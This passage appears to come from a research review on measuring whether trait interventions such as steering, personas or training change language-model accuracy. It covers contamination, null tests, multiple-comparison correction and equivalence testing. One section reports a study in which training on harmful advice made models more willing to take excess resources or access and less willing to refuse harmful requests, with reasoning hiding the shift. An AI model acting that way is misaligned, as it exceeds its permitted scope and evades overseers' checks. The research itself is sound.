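Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that contamination explains the gains. Random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 training steps, although that run later collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, had no similar gain. They argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the test. But they acknowledge that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's base and teacher models are both contaminated on MATH-500, so this experiment can't rule out contamination.

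*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes which layers such training acts through to switch a model from reasoning to recall. It treats every question the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

Contamination probably explains much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though not necessarily all of it. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can bring Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". If uninformative rewards can add 21 percentage points, a similar gain after trait training is weak evidence that the trait improved reasoning.

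### How contamination distorts trait effects

Memorised answers can hide a loss of ability. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 10 pp on questions that a model has to work out, but leaves memorised answers intact. The measured loss is 6 pp if the model has memorised 40% of the test, and only 2 pp if it has memorised 80%. A 500-question test would probably miss a 2 pp loss.

The opposite error is also possible. Recall of memorised answers can depend on familiar wording, so placing a persona before the question or steering the activations might disrupt it. The resulting drop in score could be mistaken for a loss of reasoning ability, even though the model solves new problems as well as before.

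Training adds a third route, because the trait data may contain test questions. People paste homework and exam questions into chatbots, so old chat logs such as ShareGPT could include some, along with answers. Data written for trait training can also closely resemble a test, as Shi and colleagues' task-aligned examples did with GSM8K and MedQA. A tester can search the data for long strings of words that also appear in the test, but this will miss paraphrases and translations. A control copy trained on the same questions with neutral replies has the same advantage, so comparing the trait copy with it is fairer than comparing the trait copy with the original model.

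### The effect on old questions minus the effect on fresh ones

All three distortions depend on old questions, so a tester can look for them by measuring the trait's effect twice, on an old public test and on a fresh one of the same kind:

contamination part = (trait score − baseline score on old questions) − (trait score − baseline score on fresh questions)

The effect on fresh questions is the better estimate of what the trait does to ability. Some invented results show how to read the two together, in percentage points:

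| Likely explanation | Effect on old | Effect on fresh | Old minus fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss, no contamination effect | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Memory hides a loss | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Trait disturbs recall | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Trait data contained the old questions | +5 | 0 | +5 |

Hidden losses and leaked training data both give +5, so a study should report the two effects as well as their difference.

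Shao and colleagues' AIME results allow a rough version of the calculation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 pp on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, the gains from their useless and weak rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 pp. The contamination part for random rewards is therefore between 5.7 and 10.6 pp. This result alone is weak evidence, because each year has only 30 problems. If the changes on individual problems had a standard deviation of 25 pp, the standard error of the difference between the two years' gains would be about 6.5 pp.

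The difference between the effects on old and fresh questions is noisier than either effect because the two sets of questions are separate samples. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong in both GSM8K's 1,319 problems and a set of 1,200 fresh ones, the standard errors of the two effects are 0.87 and 0.91 percentage points, and the standard error of their difference is 1.26 points. The comparison can then reliably detect an effect of contamination of about 3.5 points or more.

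The two sets also need to be equally hard. If the fresh questions are harder, a trait may affect scores on them differently for reasons unrelated to memory, such as scores on the old test already being near the maximum. When building GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, among other things. If a trait is trained into the weights, the fresh questions must also be newer than the trait data and any model that helped to write it.

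## What a claim should show before it is believed

Suppose a team claims that steering a model toward carefulness adds 2 percentage points (pp) to its baseline score of 80% on arithmetic word problems. The model is open and has about 9 billion parameters. Most of the checks this claim needs require few resources, but several work only if the team plans them before seeing any results.

### Before the test

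"Carefulness helps" is too loose to test, because a higher score on any one of several benchmarks, steering strengths or models would seem to confirm it. A usable hypothesis specifies one comparison, such as "On new arithmetic word problems, at the chosen strength, steering toward carefulness gives higher accuracy than steering in control directions." The plan should also specify the token limit and how to handle unreadable replies, since either choice can change a score by more than 2 percentage points.

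The team then decides on the smallest effect that matters, which depends on the use. If careful replies are three times as long, a gain below 2 percentage points (pp) may not justify the extra length. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of ±5 pp for differences within a group of eight similar models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 pp. It also reported results at ±3 and ±7 pp. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used ±10 pp, the tolerance of its difficulty levels. Those margins suit their purposes, but a 2 pp gain would count as no difference under either.

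If 10% of the questions are answered correctly in one condition but not the other, the team needs 1,960 questions, by the power formula, to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. It plans for 2,200. GSM8K's test set has fewer than that, so the team has to add new problems, which it also needs to check for contamination.

The team should calculate three steering directions for carefulness rather than one, each from different texts, for example about checking each step, reading the question closely and avoiding haste. If only one of them raises the score, carefulness in general is probably not the reason. The controls should include a random direction, a direction from shuffled answers, and a direction for an unrelated trait such as formality, all scaled to the same length. The formality direction tests whether any consistent change of manner would raise the score.

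### Choosing the strength on separate questions

The team will have to try several layers and strengths. Suppose it tests ten settings on 200 questions, 10% of them discordant, so that each measured change has a standard error of 2.2 pp. If the errors are independent and all ten settings are useless, the best will still look about 3.4 pp (1.5 standard errors) better than the baseline on average. In practice the settings share one baseline run, and an unlucky baseline raises all ten changes equally without affecting which looks best. If half the variance comes from the baseline, the best setting's expected apparent gain falls to 2.4 pp, still more than the claimed gain.

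In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A score can be biased even if the model never learns the questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions, freeze them, and report results on another. The second set also has to be large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate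 was still off by about 6 points.

### Running the baseline against itself

A null test compares two conditions that can't truly differ. The simplest one runs the baseline twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, studied ways to run a model more efficiently, such as storing its weights less precisely. Before any such change, Qwen2.5 7B solved 19 of 27 mathematical problems in one run and 15 in another. A trait tested on those 27 problems could therefore have appeared to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points while having no effect.

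A second null test checks the software by running the steering code with the strength set to zero, which should leave the model's answers unchanged apart from chance and rounding. If two ordinary runs agree but the zero-strength run differs from both, the code probably has a bug. Kaplan used an equivalent test, which exposed two bugs during development that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

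Null tests miss some faults. A grader that favours careful-sounding prose will pass, because two runs of the same model sound equally careful. A measurement that always gives zero will pass too, so the team also needs a positive control, a change known to lower accuracy, such as a token limit that is too short. Kaplan included two drastic shortcuts whose losses earlier experiments had put at 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point quality scale. The new experiment measured losses of 1.07 and 1.67 points. The earlier results predicted the sizes of these losses poorly, partly because the new prompts included harder problems, but the method could clearly detect a loss.

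### Did the model become more careful?

A manipulation check measures whether the intervention changed the trait. For carefulness, a judge could rate replies to a separate set of questions without knowing which condition each reply came from, and a program could count how often the model checks a result. If accuracy rises but carefulness doesn't, something else caused the gain. If neither changes, the experiment hasn't tested whether carefulness affects accuracy.

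The judge should rate the replies. Measuring the activations would be circular, because steering moves them along the carefulness direction by construction, whether or not the model behaves differently.

The team can get more evidence by steering at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the chosen strength. If the claim is right, carefulness ratings should rise with the strength, and accuracy should rise with them until the steering starts to damage the model. An accuracy gain at one strength, with none at the strengths on either side, is more likely to be chance.

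Increasing the dose of an intervention can change other things too. When Hu and colleagues assigned models a "safety monitor" role, refusals on one test rose by 8.9 pp with the shortest description and 17.7 pp with the longest. Without neutral text of the same lengths for comparison, this pattern could be due to length alone. Steering experiments need control directions at every strength for the same reason.

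Steering toward the opposite trait is another easy check. If steering toward carefulness adds 2.0 pp and steering toward carelessness adds 1.6 pp, the part due to the trait is only half the difference, or 0.2 pp. Repeating the experiment with new sampling seeds and recalculated directions shows whether the result is stable, and repeating it on another model family shows whether it applies beyond one model.

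### Kaplan's drift study as a working model

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied most of these checks to training. The study measured disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave, so the results don't show whether training affects accuracy. The design would work equally well with test questions.

Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning stage. All copies learned from answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Only that share changes, so the design isolates its effect. Each model's copy trained entirely on correct advice is the matched control.

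The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. Each question had six wordings, and declining counted as the right answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the trained Qwen copies declined than the control did.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
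| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful advice was practically the same as the control with reasoning on, but showed a 30-point shift with reasoning off. In a manipulation check on new medical questions, this copy gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

In a separate run, allowing at most 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the shift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the shift, but the evidence for this is weak, and Kaplan added the comparison after seeing the data.

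A carefulness effect could depend on reasoning in the same way. Steering a model to check its work might help when it answers at once but not when reasoning is on, because it already checks. Reasoning could also mask a loss that reappears when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan's results don't show whether accuracy behaves like this, so the team has to test both settings and report the token limits.

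The null tests showed no more differences than chance would produce, which is about two in 40 for each set of questions. Every copy answered every question twice, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for accepting human oversight, and 0 of 40 for refusing harmful requests. Results from two training seeds were also close, with shifts of 12.4 and 12.1 points for fully harmful advice with reasoning on.

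Training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. Without this matched control, a researcher comparing the harmful-advice model with the original would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice. Correct advice also shifted an internal measure of "power-seeking", although the model had not become more self-interested. That shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice. Internal measures are therefore a poor manipulation check unless the researcher compares them with a matched control.

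The study has weaknesses. Most doses had only one training run, readings from different servers differed by up to 3 percentage points, and Kaplan did not calculate how large an effect the study could have missed until after collecting the data. With reasoning on, the control answered 97% of questions correctly, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

### Correcting for many tests

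If the team tests three models on four benchmarks at five strengths, it makes 60 comparisons. Even if carefulness has no effect, about three will be significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 95%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be below 0.05/60, or 0.083%. Holm's method is at least as sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. In exploratory work, a researcher may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which allows about 5% of the results declared significant to be false.

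Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Without correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of the six comparisons was falsely significant 19% of the time. With Bonferroni's correction, the rate was 4%. On real MMLU-Pro results for six open models, 5 of 15 differences were significant before correction and 3 were significant after it.

To detect the same effect at the stricter threshold that corrects for 60 tests, the team would need about 2.2 times as many questions. The team can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance, because that comparison needs no correction and the other 59 can serve as supporting evidence.

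Correcting for multiple comparisons also does not fix a standard error that is too small. In their first paper on tone, Dobariya and Kumar compared ten pairs of tones and found eight significant differences. Their test ignored question noise, but Holm's correction would still have kept seven of the eight.

Free software handles much of the calculation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads a table with one row per answer and returns paired tests, intervals for grouped questions, and Holm or false-discovery corrections. A team can enter each steering condition as if it were a separate model. Chandrahas used the library to reanalyse published MMLU scores for nine models. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Answers to individual questions were not public, so the analysis was unpaired,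 and a paired one might have found more of the gaps significant.

The library's quick sample-size formula assumes unpaired scores, so it usually overestimates the number of questions needed. The library also has no equivalence test, though its confidence intervals can serve the same purpose.

### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that carefulness has no effect, because few effects reach significance in a small test. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, using two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

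Suppose the measured effect is +0.3 pp with a standard error of 0.5 pp. The 90% interval is 0.3 ± 1.645 × 0.5, or −0.5 to +1.1 pp. The team has therefore shown that the effect is within ±2 pp, but not that it is within ±1 pp. The table compares this result with three others the team might get, using a margin of ±2 pp.

| Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
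| +2.0 pp | 0.7 pp | +0.6 to +3.4 | +0.8 to +3.2 | A real gain of uncertain size |
| +1.2 pp | 0.4 pp | +0.4 to +2.0 | +0.5 to +1.9 | A real gain, smaller than 2 pp |
| +0.3 pp | 0.5 pp | −0.7 to +1.3 | −0.5 to +1.1 | No gain detected, and any effect is smaller than 2 pp |
| +1.0 pp | 1.5 pp | −1.9 to +3.9 | −1.5 to +3.5 | Undecided |

An effect can be real but too small to matter, as in the second row. In *NOLLI*, four models had detectable differences between English and Korean puzzles, but these were at most 4.8 percentage points, within the margin of ±10 points.

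*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used results from compressed models to calculate how many questions such tests need. For a margin of ±2 percentage points, typical numbers were 2,164 questions on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 749 on GPQA. The number depends on the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, so harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions.

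Singh's figures are too low for the stated 80% power. The formula, 6.18 × d/m², where d is the discordant share and m is the margin, assumes a true effect of zero. But the estimate can then fall above the upper limit or below the lower one, and the chance of passing both tests is only 60%. For 80% power the multiplier is 8.56, which raises the figures to about 3,000, 1,640 and 1,040. GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, is then too small. The carefulness team, with 10% of its questions discordant, needs 2,140, so its 2,200 are just enough. Halving the margin to ±1 pp would require four times as many questions.

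Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. A claim that a trait leaves capability intact has the same form, so it should also be tested against a margin stated in advance. Equal averages aren't enough for every purpose, either. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where Singh found identical accuracy, the two models got different questions right.

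### Matching the checks to the claim

A team doesn't need every check for every claim. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Claim | Checks to add |
|---|---|
| The score rose in this test | One main comparison fixed in advance, enough questions, settings chosen on other questions, a null test, counts of unreadable replies |
| Carefulness caused the rise | Several trait versions and matched controls, a manipulation check, several doses, the opposite trait |
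| The model can do something new | Equal token budgets, a generous test setup, several attempts per question, fresh questions, reasoning on and off |
| The effect is general | Other model families and kinds of task |

If the trait comes from training, the second claim also needs several training runs for both the trait and the control.

A small team can do what the first two rows require. Two baseline runs, a zero-strength run, three carefulness directions, three controls, the opposite trait and two further strengths make 12 conditions. With 2,200 questions per condition and about 300 tokens per reply, that is 26,400 replies, or about 8 million tokens. A 9-billion-parameter model can generate them in hours on one good graphics card. Kaplan generated the replies for the study of cheaper methods on a single card.

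Reasoning can make replies ten times as long, so the team might test only the main comparison with reasoning on. Repeating the training runs takes even more compute. A team that can train only one copy per condition should describe the result as a difference between two trained copies, because it can't yet say what the training recipe does on average.

When money is short, it makes more sense to test fewer models and tasks, and claim less, than to drop the controls. An effect on one model with good controls is a more usable finding than an average over six models without them, which may not reveal anything about the trait.

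### Is the standard too strict for exploratory work?

Researchers looking for new effects may object that these rules would stop them from following up a surprise. Most surprises turn up in small, loose experiments, and a strict threshold would discard some real effects.

The objection is partly right. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a rewritten instruction, including one that chose the best version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None of these rules beat keeping whichever version scored best over a whole run, so strictness during the search may gain nothing. The figure that researchers report at the end does need a strict test, and they can get it by testing the final instruction on fresh questions, which doesn't slow the search.

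Kaplan's drift study had two stages. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour with few questions and showed a drop of about 18 points on self-interest. Kaplan then tested self-interest with new questions and corrected the estimate to 12 points.

An exploratory paper can meet a lighter standard with little extra work by stating how many settings the researchers tried, how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Dobariya and Kumar called their first experiments preliminary. If 10% of their 50 questions switched between right and wrong, the smallest reliably detectable effect was 12.5 pp. Reporting that figure beside the 4 pp result would have been a clearer warning than the word "preliminary".

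### The main studies against the list

The table covers only checks that apply to prompts, steering and training alike. "Partly" means a study had a useful comparison but no neutral change of the same kind and size. "None chosen" means the main result did not depend on picking the best setting.

| Study and intervention | Matched control | Opposite trait or several doses | Settings chosen without the test scores | Two or more model families | Most useful addition |
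|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, emotional sentences | No | No | No | Yes | Neutral sentences |
| Dobariya and Kumar, tone, 2025 | No | Yes | None chosen | No | More questions |
| Dobariya and Kumar, tone, 2026 | No | Yes | None chosen | Yes | Neutral sentences |
| Zheng and colleagues, roles | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Neutral text of equal length |
| Hu and colleagues, expert roles | Partly | Yes | None chosen | Yes | Neutral text of equal length |
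| Chen and colleagues, Big Five steering | No | Yes | Not in the routing system | Yes | Randomly chosen neurons |
| Herbster and colleagues, honesty and compassion steering | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Random directions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth training | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training on unaltered replies |
| Shi and colleagues, warmth training | Yes | In prompts only | None chosen | Yes | Several training runs |
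| Kaplan, harmful-advice training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A test of accuracy |
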